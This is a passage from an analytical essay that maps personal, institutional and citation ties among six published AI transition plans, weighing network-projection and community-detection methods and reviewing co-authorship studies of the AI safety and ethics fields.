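Overlaps that are unlikely to arise by chance can also have ordinary explanations. In a pool of 1,000, the chance that the MIRI treaty would share three or more of its ten names with *AI 2027* is about 4%, but two of the three shared readers are MIRI staff. The chance that Tegmark and Tallinn would both appear on Aguirre's list and Hendrycks's is less than 2%, but Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute and Aguirre runs it. In both cases the shared employer or institute explains most of the overlap,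 so counting the readers as a further tie would largely count the same connection twice.

The lists are also incomplete. *AI 2027* leaves at least a hundred or so of its reviewers off its list, and Aschenbrenner leaves his draft readers off his. When a name is missing from a list, its entry in an affiliation table should therefore usually be blank, as it would be for an unchecked career, rather than 0.

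### What thanks can mean

Richard Ngo helped critique and improve Plan A while its authors were writing it, according to thezvi. He also recommended removing all the dates so that people would pay attention to the details instead of the year 2040. The authors kept the dates and put one in the title.

Ngo then published a critique, *Selective Optimism*, objecting that readers can't easily tell which parts of the scenario are goals and which are there for realism. He also questioned the emphasis on a race with China. Larsen answered that people in Washington already think and talk in those terms. Someone who saw only that Ngo had helped with Plan A might wrongly conclude that he supported it or that the authors had dealt with his objections.

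Andy Masley, another early reviewer, describes himself as agnostic about how hard it is to align AI and about the economics of advanced AI. He therefore took the plan's main assumptions on both as given, looked for holes in what followed from them, and was surprised at how few he could find. His review is useful evidence that the plan is consistent, but not evidence that its assumptions are true, and two plans are most likely to share an error in their assumptions.

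Some acknowledgments are little more than courtesy. An author may thank everyone who opened the document, and a well-known name can make a text look more authoritative than that person's short comment justifies. Scher and colleagues guard against this with a disclaimer. Explaining what each reader changed would help outsiders much more, but few authors do so.

The AI Futures Project's bounties could produce such a record. The project offers $100 to anyone who finds an error in *AI 2027*, and at least $250 to anyone who changes its authors' minds about an important forecast enough that they would have written the scenario substantially differently. A public list of those payments would document advice that the authors accepted. Comparing it with the list of reviewers could show whether the critics or the friends had more effect.

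Mowshowitz's collection of reactions to Plan A includes five reviewers of *AI 2027*, himself among them. Greenblatt co-wrote the new plan, and Shlegeris praised it. Steven Adler was grateful for it but called it "by no means perfect". Ngo criticized it. Mowshowitz wanted people to consider it seriously but declined to endorse it. These five aren't a random sample of the 79 reviewers, because people with strong opinions are more likely to post them. Their responses do suggest that people who reviewed one plan are more likely to engage with the next one than to agree with it.

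People who have read little of each other's drafts can also come close to agreeing. Scher and colleagues thank Nate Soares of MIRI, who isn't on the *AI 2027* list. He called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen. He doubted it would work as written, arguing that people working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers when the honest answer was likely to be that they should back off. But he thought trying Plan A might produce evidence that would persuade world leaders to halt.

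### Rivals who write together

Co-authorship is usually a stronger tie than reviewing, because co-authors all have to accept the same text. Some co-authors in this debate were opponents before they wrote together.

In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* came out, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argued that AI would change the world gradually, as earlier technologies had. The AI Futures Project's long reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six of their theses, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy. The reply also links to three debates, in which Kokotajlo debated Narayanan and Kapoor separately and Lifland debated Kapoor. It gives its opponents "major thanks" for the effort they put into engaging.

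In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss why these exchanges are difficult. They devote one section to why a middle ground between the two positions is hard to find, and another to why people committed to one worldview struggle to understand the other.

In November 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan published a joint article with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), begins with each side's view. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, with progress accelerating once AIs automate AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan expect steady growth from year to year.

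The five agree on more than their titles suggest. Unless and until strong AGI arrives, they expect AI to behave like a normal technology. They expect existing benchmarks to be saturated by 2028, but don't think high scores will translate directly into automating real jobs. They also expect AI systems to keep failing at some routine tasks, and to remain unsuitable through at least 2029 for work where errors are unacceptable. According to a summary of the article by Kapoor and the others, the two sides' policy priorities also converge substantially.

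The two teams now count as one source on the points in that article, because they worked out the text together. But their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among five colleagues would be. The teams had started far apart and had argued in public for months, so neither had an obvious reason to concede a point it didn't believe. They remain as independent of each other as they were before on everything the article leaves in dispute, above all what happens once AI can do AI research.

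Abecassis contributed ideas to *AI 2027*, while Kapoor spent much of the year arguing against it. But a record of co-authorship alone would wrongly show Kokotajlo as more closely tied to Kapoor, because Kokotajlo and Abecassis never signed a document together.

RAND researchers have tried to narrow the same kind of disagreement. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that humanity needs two things before it can benefit from AI: a way for people to live alongside AI while keeping meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to build it. Chessen, who reviewed *AI 2027*, is one of the five authors. (Baker is James Baker, not Mauricio Baker, who also reviewed *AI 2027*.) This is a small tie, but RAND's work on AGI otherwise looks fairly separate from the AI safety field.

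People at directly competing companies write technical papers together. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, has seven authors. Four work at Apollo, a company that tests AI models for deception, and the others are Gabriel Wu of OpenAI, Richard Qi of Anthropic and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood. The paper proposes a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common in a model during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The aim is to identify the pressures that make bad traits spread, so that developers can deal with the cause.

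According to a note under the authors' names, the research agenda and the broader judgments about how such work could reduce the risks from AI belong to the Apollo Research authors and don't necessarily reflect the views of the outside authors or their employers. In co-authoring the paper, Wu, Qi and Shlegeris put their names to a framework and its tests, but took no position on how fast their companies should move.

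## Turning the records into a network

Shared jobs, grants and reviewers connect the six plans in so many ways that it is hard to keep all the ties in mind at once. A network makes this easier by showing each plan as a point and each tie as a line between two plans, so anyone can count the separate groups. But the count depends on which plans and ties are included and how much weight each tie gets. Someone who makes those choices after seeing the network can get almost any count from one to six.

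### Listing the plans and the people

The first step is to settle the list of plans before looking at any ties. If you find new plans by following authors to their colleagues, every plan you add comes with a tie, and the field will look close-knit whether or not it is. *What holds AI safety together?*, a co-authorship study by social science PhD students, uses 200 hand-picked papers and warns that the network's shape depends on that choice. One reader guessed that adding the papers listed on the websites of several nonprofits and fellowship programs would bring the total to 400 or 500.

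Rival authors' lists of proposals are a better starting point, because those authors were not looking for ties. Besides the three rival proposals already mentioned, Larsen links to an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a paper from OpenAI and the White House's AI Action Plan. Scher and colleagues sort proposals into five approaches, one of which, racing ahead while slowing opponents, includes both Aschenbrenner's essay and an early one by Amodei. Neither list includes Google DeepMind's plan, which has the fewest documented ties of the six, so relying on these lists would make the field look more connected than it is.

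The next step is to record each fact on its own line, with the person, organization, role, dates and source. For example, the line for Aschenbrenner's time at OpenAI would list his essay and Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) as sources, with an end date of June 2024 at the latest and no start date.

Names can be ambiguous. In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, Newman built networks from more than two million scientific papers and made each network twice. One version identified people by surname and first initial, which sometimes merges two people, and the other used all their initials, which sometimes splits one person in two. The biomedical database had 1.09 million authors by the first method and 1.52 million by the second, and the true number is probably in between. The same approach works for doubtful names among a plan's reviewers, such as the Sam Bowman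 who read *AI 2027*. An analyst can build the network with and without the doubtful link and see whether anything changes.

### From a table to a network

The records then go into an affiliation table, B, with a row for each plan and a column for each organization or person. The excerpt below covers four plans. A blank means that nobody has published enough to tell whether the plan is linked to that organization or person.

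| Plan | OpenAI (job) | MIRI (job) | Karnofsky (thanked) | Shulman (thanked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Aschenbrenner | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Amodei | 1 | 0 | | |
| Scher and colleagues | 0 | 1 | | |

To turn the table into a network, multiply B by its transpose, Bᵀ, which is the same table with rows and columns swapped. The result, W = BBᵀ, has a row and a column for every plan. Each cell counts the columns in which both plans have a 1:

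w(i, j) = Σₖ B(i, k) · B(j, k)

The AI Futures Project and Aschenbrenner both have a 1 under OpenAI, Karnofsky and Shulman, so their cell is 3. The AI Futures Project shares only OpenAI with Amodei and only MIRI with Scher and colleagues, so both of those cells are 1. Each diagonal cell pairs a plan with itself and counts all of that plan's 1s, which is 4 for the AI Futures Project.

This calculation counts blanks as 0. If Karnofsky and Shulman had both commented on Amodei's essays, the AI Futures Project's cell with Amodei would be 3 instead of 1, so the entry should be a range from 1 to 3.

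Each author also needs a column. David Abecassis signed the MIRI treaty and contributed to *AI 2027*, so his column has a 1 for both plans. Without that column, the table would omit the closest link between them.

Projection always loses information, as *How to project a bipartite network?* (2007) points out. The OpenAI column links three plans to one another. Three reviewers who had each read a different pair of those plans would produce the same three links, even though all three plans would have no single source in common. A column with d plans creates d(d − 1)/2 links, according to *Basic Notions for the Analysis of Large Affiliation Networks / Bipartite Graphs*, so one funder that had supported all six groups would create all 15 possible links by itself. The original table is therefore worth keeping and checking whenever the network shows a tight cluster.

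### How much each link should count

Two people who write a paper by themselves probably know each other better than two people on a paper with thirty authors. Newman's 2001 rule assumes authors divide their time equally among their co-authors, so each pair on a paper with n authors gets a weight of 1/(n − 1). Plan A has six authors, so each pair gets a weight of 1/5, or 0.20.

A pair's total weight is the sum of their weights from each piece they wrote together. Kokotajlo and Larsen wrote *AI 2027* with three others, Plan A with four others and the *Common Ground* article with three others, so their total is 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/4 = 0.70. Kokotajlo's weight with Ryan Greenblatt, who signed only Plan A, is 0.20. His weight with Sayash Kapoor, an opponent who co-wrote *Common Ground*, is higher, at 0.25, because the weight roughly measures how much two people have worked together and is a poor guide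 to whether they agree.

*What holds AI safety together?* uses 1/√(n − 1) and calls it Newman's weighting, but Newman's own formula has no square root. The variant gives each pair of authors on Plan A a weight of 0.45 instead of 0.20. The ratio between the two weights grows with the number of authors. Each pair on Google DeepMind's thirty-author plan gets 0.03 under Newman's rule and 0.19 under the variant. Each author's weights from one paper add up to 1 under Newman's rule, but under the variant they add up to 2.2 for an author of Plan A and 5.4 for an author of Google DeepMind's plan, so large teams count for much more.

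The choice between Newman's rule and the variant can change a link's weight considerably. The treaty's bibliography includes a July 2025 report on verifying AI agreements, whose 27 authors include Aaron Scher, who signed the treaty, and Corin Katzke, who helped draft *Superintelligence Strategy*. Newman's rule gives the link between them a weight of 0.04. The variant gives it 0.20, the same weight Newman's rule gives a link between two authors of Plan A.

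#### Common columns and long rows

Very common columns should count for less, for much the same reason. Suppose 1,000 people might plausibly write a transition plan, and 300 of them have worked at one big company and 20 at one small institute. Two people picked at random would both have worked at the company about 9% of the time, but at the institute only about 0.04% of the time, so sharing the institute is much stronger evidence of a particular connection. *Bayesian one-mode projection for dynamic bipartite graphs* (2012) notes that if every column counts equally, the few most common ones can link almost everything to everything else.

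A simple fix is to give each pair of plans in a column a weight of 1/(d − 1), where d is the number of plans in that column. OpenAI would then add 0.5 to each of its three pairs, and MIRI would add 1 to its only pair. With only six plans, d is a crude measure of how common an employer is, and the number of people who have worked there would be better.

Plans with long rows cause a similar problem because plain counting favors whichever plan has the most entries, as *Inferring monopartite projections of bipartite networks* (2016) explains. The Jaccard correction, described in the textbook *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021), divides the number of shared entries by the number of distinct entries across both rows. *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* thank two of the same people out of 86 distinct names, which gives 0.02. *Superintelligence Strategy* and *Keep the Future Human*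 also share two names, but out of only 28, which gives 0.07.

A null model tests whether an overlap is larger than chance would produce. One version shuffles the 1s in the table many times, keeping every row and column total the same, and counts how often two plans share at least as many columns as in the real table. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, ran 1,000 shuffles for each of their null models on a network of 4,564 authors. Six plans are too few for this to work well. Even if all 15 pairs were unrelated and the tests were independent, there would be a 54% chance that at least one pair passed the usual 5% threshold.

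#### Old ties

People forget old colleagues' arguments and organizations change, so one option is to halve a tie's weight at fixed intervals. Amodei left OpenAI almost six years before publishing *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A half-life of five years would leave a little under half of that tie's weight, and a half-life of two years would leave about an eighth.

Nobody has measured the right half-life for a tie through a shared employer. A cutoff is simpler, but it drops older ties entirely. Newman applied one by using only papers from 1995 to 1999, partly so that the network would stay roughly the same over that period. A five-year limit on past jobs would remove Amodei's tie to OpenAI.

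### The fifteen pairs

Six plans make 15 pairs. The records don't support precise weights, so each pair gets one of three grades. A tie is strong if someone helped write both plans, or worked for both groups while they were writing them. It is weak if the authors share a past employer, a fellowship program, a funder or a reviewer, or if an author of one plan reviewed the other. Otherwise the pair is graded "none found", though a tie may still exist.

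| Pair | Tie | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues – AI Futures Project | **Strong** | Abecassis signed the treaty and wrote an alternate branch of *AI 2027* |
| Scher and colleagues – Hendrycks and colleagues | Weak | Open Philanthropy grants to MIRI (2020) and the Center for AI Safety (2022) |
| Scher and colleagues – Aschenbrenner | None found | |
| Scher and colleagues – Amodei | None found | Evan Hubinger has worked for both organizations but signed neither plan |
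| Scher and colleagues – Shah and colleagues | None found | Earlier careers of the thirty authors not checked |
| AI Futures Project – Aschenbrenner | Weak | OpenAI; Karnofsky and Shulman |
| AI Futures Project – Hendrycks and colleagues | Weak | MATS; Jaan Tallinn; Aidan O'Gara |
| AI Futures Project – Amodei | Weak | OpenAI |
| AI Futures Project – Shah and colleagues | Weak | Neel Nanda co-wrote one plan and reviewed *AI 2027* |
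| Aschenbrenner – Hendrycks and colleagues | None found | Collin Burns, whom Aschenbrenner thanks, once worked with Hendrycks |
| Aschenbrenner – Amodei | Weak | OpenAI |
| Aschenbrenner – Shah and colleagues | None found | |
| Hendrycks and colleagues – Amodei | None found | Google only, in different parts of the company |
| Hendrycks and colleagues – Shah and colleagues | None found | Google only; Schmidt was an executive |
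| Amodei – Shah and colleagues | None found | Amodei left Google Brain years before it merged with DeepMind |

Of the 15 pairs of plans, one has a strong tie, six have weak ties, and eight have none. If only strong ties count, the plans form five groups: the treaty with the AI Futures Project's plan, and the other four plans each alone. The strong tie is a judgment call, because Abecassis's branch isn't part of the main scenario. If the branch isn't counted as authorship, there are six groups.

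If weak ties also count, all six plans form a single group, because the other five each have a tie to the plan from the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit with many readers. Most of the field's apparent unity comes from this one organization. Without its plan, the other five fall into three groups: the treaty with *Superintelligence Strategy*, Aschenbrenner's plan with Amodei's, and Google DeepMind's alone.

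Small changes to the rules also change the grouping. Without Nanda's review of *AI 2027*, Google DeepMind's plan would drop out of the large group, leaving two groups. A five-year limit on past jobs would separate Amodei's plan too. Counting all of Google as one employer would instead add three weak ties, and the other five plans would then stay connected even without the AI Futures Project's plan.

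I think the six-group and one-group counts are both misleading. The six-group count leaves out Abecassis's work on *AI 2027*, and the one-group count joins two plans because of one reviewer among hundreds.

### Groups within a connected network

Counting connected groups can also put two plans in the same group when they have no documented tie to each other. This happens with the treaty and *Situational Awareness*, because both have a tie to the AI Futures Project's plan. Community detection is meant to avoid this by looking for sets of plans that have more ties among themselves than expected by chance.

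The most common method compares the actual weight of each tie with an expected weight, which is the product of the two plans' total weights divided by the sum of all the plans' totals. If a strong tie counts as 2 and a weak one as 1, the AI Futures Project's plan has a total of 6, the treaty has a total of 3, and all six totals add up to 16. The expected weight is therefore 6 × 3 / 16 = 1.125. The actual weight is higher, at 2, which favors putting the two plans in the same group.

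The algorithm then looks for the grouping that maximizes the sum, over all pairs in the same group, of

actual weight − γ × expected weight

where γ is the resolution setting. A low γ makes it easy for plans to join a group, so there are few large groups. A high γ makes it hard, so there are many small ones. For the 15 pairs above, the best groupings are these:

| Resolution (γ) | Groups | Best grouping |
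|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | All six plans together |
| 1 | 2 | Aschenbrenner and Amodei; the other four |
| 1.5 | 3 | Aschenbrenner and Amodei; the treaty and *Superintelligence Strategy*; the AI Futures Project and Google DeepMind |
| 3 | 5 | Aschenbrenner and Amodei; the other four each alone |
| 5 | 6 | Every plan alone |

The usual setting is 1, but that doesn't make it right for deciding whose judgments to count separately. At 1.5, the method even splits the only pair with a strong tie. It gives less weight to the AI Futures Project's tie to the treaty because the AI Futures Project has ties to everyone. The treaty and *Superintelligence Strategy* have few other ties, so the method pairs them because of two old grants from the same funder. Those grants are a poor reason to think the two plans reflect closer judgments.

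The results also depend on how much more a strong tie counts than a weak one. If both count the same, two different groupings score exactly the same at a setting of 1. One puts the treaty and *Superintelligence Strategy* with the AI Futures Project's plan, and the other puts Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's plans with it. For only six plans, reading the table of pairs is more informative than running community detection. The algorithm would be much more useful for sixty plans, because nobody could take in all 1,770 pairs, provided that whoever ran it published the groupings at several settings.

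### Checking the reference lists

Bibliographic coupling measures how much two documents rely on the same literature. It needs no biographies, so it can find common sources that job histories miss. Count the references that appear in both lists, then divide by the square root of the product of the two lists' lengths:

coupling = shared references / √(length of list 1 × length of list 2)

The result is 0 if the lists have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical.

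The MIRI treaty has 87 references and *Superintelligence Strategy* has 52. They share six, which gives 6 / √(87 × 52), or about 0.09. The six are *Situational Awareness*, the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, a MIRI report on verification, two RAND reports and a Hoover Institution report on defending against dangerous AI.

Three of the six shared references come from people or organizations connected to the plans. Scher co-wrote the MIRI report, Hendrycks directed the center that published the statement, and Schmidt co-wrote the Hoover report. Without those three references, the coupling falls to about 0.05. Jason Matheny, who runs RAND, also co-wrote the Hoover report, so people from RAND contributed to half of the shared references. A table of the signatories' employers would not show this connection, because none of the seven people who signed these two plans has a documented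 job at RAND.

The two plans came out eight months apart, and at least 20 of the treaty's references did not exist when Hendrycks and colleagues published theirs. Leaving out those 20 raises the coupling only slightly, to about 0.10. Judging whether 0.10 is high would require comparing each plan with other AI policy papers that have no ties to its authors.

Both groups cite Aschenbrenner, but neither wants the race he recommends, so a shared reference doesn't show agreement. The method is also harder to apply to essays and websites, because somebody has to collect scattered links and footnotes into a list and decide whether a passing link counts as much as a source for an important number.

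### Faults in the records

Plans that companies publish without naming authors are the hardest to include. The company is the only certain entry in such a plan's row, so the plan will look independent of everyone who doesn't work there, even if its writers used to work with a rival plan's authors. Signed plans can have a milder version of this problem: *We Must Pace the Frontier* lists only Amodei as an author, so any colleagues who helped draft it would not appear in the table.

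Many reviewers are also missing, and not only from the lists for *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*. Scher and colleagues thank "numerous others" besides the ten they name. People may have good reasons to stay anonymous, especially if they work for a company that the plan criticizes. So the missing names are unlikely to be a random sample, and ties to the companies may be the most likely to be missing.

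The records can also hide fellowships. A fellow who writes a paper during a program may list a university as their affiliation, so the university gets credit for work done elsewhere. *What holds AI safety together?* plans to check how often this happened in its data.

Incomplete records usually make a network look more scattered than it is. In Newman's computer science database, the average distance between two connected authors was 9.7 steps, compared with 4.6 in biomedicine. Newman suspected that poor coverage partly explained the difference.

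Uneven disclosure is worse, because it can make plans that disclose less look more independent. If the AI Futures Project had published no acknowledgments for *AI 2027*, *AI 2027* would lose its tie to Google DeepMind's plan, and its tie to the treaty would drop from strong to weak.

One remedy is to use only the kinds of tie that nearly all the authors disclose. Past employers come closest to meeting that standard. Linking the plans by past employers alone gives three groups: the four plans connected through OpenAI and MIRI, *Superintelligence Strategy* by itself, and Google DeepMind's plan by itself.

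## What co-authorship studies of AI safety have found

Six plans are too few for a null model to be very informative, but researchers have built far larger networks from AI safety papers. The two main studies seem to disagree. In Roytburg and Miller's network, most pairs of safety researchers are not linked by a chain of seven or fewer co-authorships, whereas a team of social science doctoral students found more than 95% of authors in one connected group. Much of the difference comes from how each team chose its papers.

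### Safety and ethics as separate fields

Roytburg and Miller wanted to measure the split between AI safety and AI ethics. They define AI safety as work on loss of control, deception and existential risk, and AI ethics as work on bias, fairness and accountability in systems people already use. Some ethics researchers argue that worrying about extinction takes money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Critics on the safety side find ethics recommendations too vague to build into a system. The six transition plans are mainly about dangers that fall under safety by these definitions.

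The study began with all 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, excluding two 2025 conferences whose proceedings weren't out yet. A search for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords cut these to 11,831. In a trial on 225 papers whose subjects were already known, the keywords matched 91% of the safety papers but also 41% of the papers on other subjects. So Roytburg and Miller had a language model read each title and abstract, which left 6,442 papers. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

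Those papers had 20,690 authors. Roytburg and Miller kept the 4,564 who had written at least two of the papers and linked any two who had written one together. They found that 83.1% of the links joined two safety authors or two ethics authors. Their other percentages work out to about 47 links in every 100 within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between the two. If the same authors were paired at random, only about 51 links in every 100 would be within a field.

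Part of the large gap between 83% and 51% comes from how authors are labeled. An author is "pure" safety if all their keyword matches are safety keywords, "pure" ethics if all are ethics keywords, and "mixed" otherwise. Of the 4,564 authors, 51% are mixed. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because the shared paper would make at least one of them mixed. Since 17% of the links are between safety and ethics authors, Roytburg and Miller must have assigned mixed authors to one side or the other, and they don't explain how.

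Co-authors also tend to get the same label automatically, because the paper they share counts toward both labels. Suppose every author has written three papers, a coin toss decides each paper's field, and the majority decides the author's label. Two people who share one paper would then match 62.5% of the time instead of 50%, even with no preference for their own field. People who share more papers would match more often. The real preference for one's own field is therefore probably smaller than the headline figure suggests, though this effect would have to be large to produce 83%.

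### What the two null models test

Roytburg and Miller compared their results with two kinds of randomized network. The label-shuffling test keeps every link and randomly reassigns the safety and ethics labels. If the real network has more links within fields than nearly all the shuffled ones, the labels are related to who works with whom. The degree-preserving test keeps each author's number of links but changes which authors are linked. For example, if A is linked to B and C to D, the test might link A to D and C to B instead. This shows how much of a pattern would appear just because some people have many more co-authors than others.

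The 83.1% figure passed both tests comfortably. But shuffling labels among authors also breaks the automatic match between people who share a paper, so the test can't distinguish the effect of that match from a real preference.

The tests are more revealing about bridge authors. For each pair of one safety author and one ethics author, Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chain of co-authors between them. The best-connected 5% of authors, about 228 people, carried 88.1% of these chains. (The abstract says 5% of papers, but the results are for authors.) They then removed the best-connected authors in steps and measured again, as Roytburg and Miller report:

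| Authors removed | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 150 | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

When the labels are shuffled, 86.4% of the chains still pass through the top 5%. Almost any two groups of authors in this network would therefore be connected mainly through the same few people, whether or not the groups worked on safety and ethics. The 1.7-point difference is statistically significant but small.

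Roytburg and Miller write that connectivity drops far faster in the real network than in the null models when the top authors are removed. Their figures for the top 5% don't support this. After 200 removals, the share falls by 37 points in the real network, compared with 39 points in the null model with shuffled labels and 59 points in the one with rewired links. They also stress that the share carried by the top 1% falls from 58% to zero after 100 removals, but the top 1% is only about 46 people, and their share falls to zero in both null models as well.

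Removing the top 400 authors widens the split between safety and ethics, raising the share of links within a field from 83.1% to 90.7%. The best-connected people therefore work across the divide more than others do. This is the better evidence that the link between the two fields depends on a small number of people.

The study also counted how many pairs of authors had a chain of a given length between them:

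| Pair of authors | Within 3 links | Within 5 links | Within 7 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safety | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Both ethics | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

If field labels were assigned at random, 21.5% of the mixed pairs would be within five links, so the fields are farther apart than chance would put them. Yet an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five links of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher, so ethics looks more like a scattered field than a closed group here. By seven links, the gap between mixed pairs and the average for same-field pairs is no longer statistically significant.

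The first row is the most useful for the transition plans. If 60% of pairs of safety authors aren't connected within seven links, safety researchers as a whole are not one small, close group. But the keyword list includes "jailbreaking", "distributional shift", "explainability" and even "validation", so it covers many people who have never written about superintelligence. The people behind the plans could still be very closely connected to each other.

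### Two hundred hand-picked papers

*What holds AI safety together?*, a study by doctoral students, aimed to collect the papers that people in the field regard as its canon. The students started from landmark papers and added more by following X, two AI safety forums and prominent researchers' publications. They then checked their choices against four reading lists. One was the bibliography of a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, first author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, so a plan's author had a small part in defining the field in which the study looks for connections.

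The study covered 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected group, as do 95.6% of the institutions.

It takes few links to connect a network, so one large group is weak evidence of a close community. If links between papers fell at random, each paper would need to share an author with only about three others, on average, for 95% of the papers to form one group. Papers with nine or more authors can easily reach that average. One large connected group is normal in any science where people write in teams. Newman's biomedical network, described earlier, had over a million authors and more than 90% of them were in one group, though most had surely never heard of each other.

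The students didn't report a null model and don't yet have a comparison field. Thieser, one of the students, wrote in replies to readers that they had considered comparing AI safety with another area of computer science, or with a technology close to industry such as blockchain mechanism design. A reader had suggested capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful, which Thieser thought would make a richer story but a weaker check on whether AI safety is unusual.

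Fewer than 10% of the authors in the network list different affiliations on different papers, but they make up more than 60% of the top quarter by betweenness, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest chain of co-authors between two others. Most of them moved between sectors in mid-career, while a minority were graduate students who published at a university and then took a job at a company or nonprofit.

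Here too, some of the pattern follows from how the traits are defined. Someone with only one paper in the collection can't have different affiliations on different papers, and their betweenness is zero because that paper already links all their co-authors to one another. Both traits therefore require at least two papers. The students compare the movers with everyone, but the fair comparison is with people who published just as often and didn't move.

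Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the three institutions that produced the most papers, but they ranked well below the elite universities for connections to other well-connected institutions. The students take this as a sign that the companies are insular. Google DeepMind's plan fits that interpretation, since its thirty authors all list the same employer. However, the companies' researchers can write mostly with colleagues and still read outside work, and many of them trained elsewhere.

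The students also report an assortativity of 0.087 for institutions. Assortativity is 1 if links always join similar things and about 0 if similarity makes no difference. The students take the low value to mean that universities, companies and nonprofits mix freely, and compare the field to a "trading zone", where institutions exchange knowledge, money and computing power but stay independent. Applying the usual formula to Roytburg and Miller's links gives about 0.66 for safety and ethics. If both figures are sound, subject divides researchers much more sharply than type of employer does.

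### What readers objected to

Readers of the 200-paper study mostly objected to its size and selection. One pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers and asked whether the students had included them, along with papers from SPAR and several other fellowships. Fellowship mentors come from many employers, so leaving out fellowship papers would hide many of the links between organizations. Fellows who list their universities can also make universities look more central than they are. Thieser said the team would look for a way to mark which authors were mentors or fellows.

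Another reader recommended testing the results on a much larger and less selective collection. Thieser agreed that this was an important check, but said the team had avoided keywords because they might distort the picture of such a fragmented field. That worry seems reasonable given the error rates in Roytburg and Miller's keyword trial, although their second filter appears to have dealt with most of the problem.

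A third reader wanted the study to include citations as well as co-authorship. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper in the collection with Amodei as first author, has about 5,000 papers citing it, far more than the canon contains. Thieser replied that citations are harder to interpret than co-authorship, since people also cite work they reject, and that the study was about collaboration, not influence. For the transition plans, influence matters more than collaboration, because ideas also spread between authors who have never met.

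### How the community forms

Co-authorship networks show that people worked together but not how they came to trust each other. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, studied that question in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four areas where this happens: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

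In the typical path these studies describe, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows AI safety forums. The student decides to work on reducing the risks from AI and takes a job at a company that builds language models. By then, the same community has supplied the student's reading list, career advice and much of the research the student reads after work.

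In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that newcomers came mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. Their shared books included Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and the works of William MacAskill, who later reviewed *AI 2027*. Ahmed also said that people post research on forums without peer review and that others build on it very quickly. Without referees, readers have to rely partly on an author's reputation among other readers. Navaie (2026) draws on the Princeton study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* to make the similar point that close-knit networks relying on trust and reputation risk becoming a monoculture.

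Navaie also checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside red-team test of its central claim. Ten papers coded by one person are weak evidence about the field, and the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations.

People who belong to the effective altruism community don't always agree with its ideas. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, about meeting people in effective altruism merchandise who said, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." Some computer science professors took grants from the FTX Future Fund, a large effective altruist funder until it collapsed in 2022, just to get a semester free from teaching. A table of funders would link these professors to the community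 as strongly as it links the most committed members.

Ahmed and colleagues chose to study places where the AI safety community gathers, and people who gather in the same places are likely to share a culture. Their study is therefore good evidence of how ideas and recruits move, but weaker evidence that everyone in AI safety belongs to one community. It also appeared in a special issue whose contributors reviewed one another's papers and shared an interest in the power of the AI industry. Critics of AI safety have their own circle of readers, so anyone counting independent critiques should also account for the ties between critics.

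### From papers to plans

*From paperclips to bombs*, a later study of forum discussion, found that attention shifted toward more tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT. Most forum authors wrote about the full range of risks, and the community did not split into camps. This supports the idea of a shared conversation, though people in one conversation can still recommend opposite things, as the six plans do.

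*AI discourse analyzed* found more division on Twitter. Its author started from about 50 hand-picked accounts, followed their connections outward and used an AI model to sort about 740 accounts into five groups by their views. One group wants an immediate international moratorium, and another thinks good institutions and safeguards can make AGI safe. The project was exploratory, and because the groups are based on opinions, they can't show whether people who agree reached their views separately. But it also compared hand-picked writings about where AI is heading, which are closer to the transition plans than any conference paper.

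*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) added work from 35 organizations and from selected individuals to its collection of safety papers. The organizations include Anthropic, DeepMind and the Center for AI Safety, where people who wrote three of the plans worked. Searching by organization finds papers that keyword searches miss, but it means the field is defined partly by which employers are chosen.

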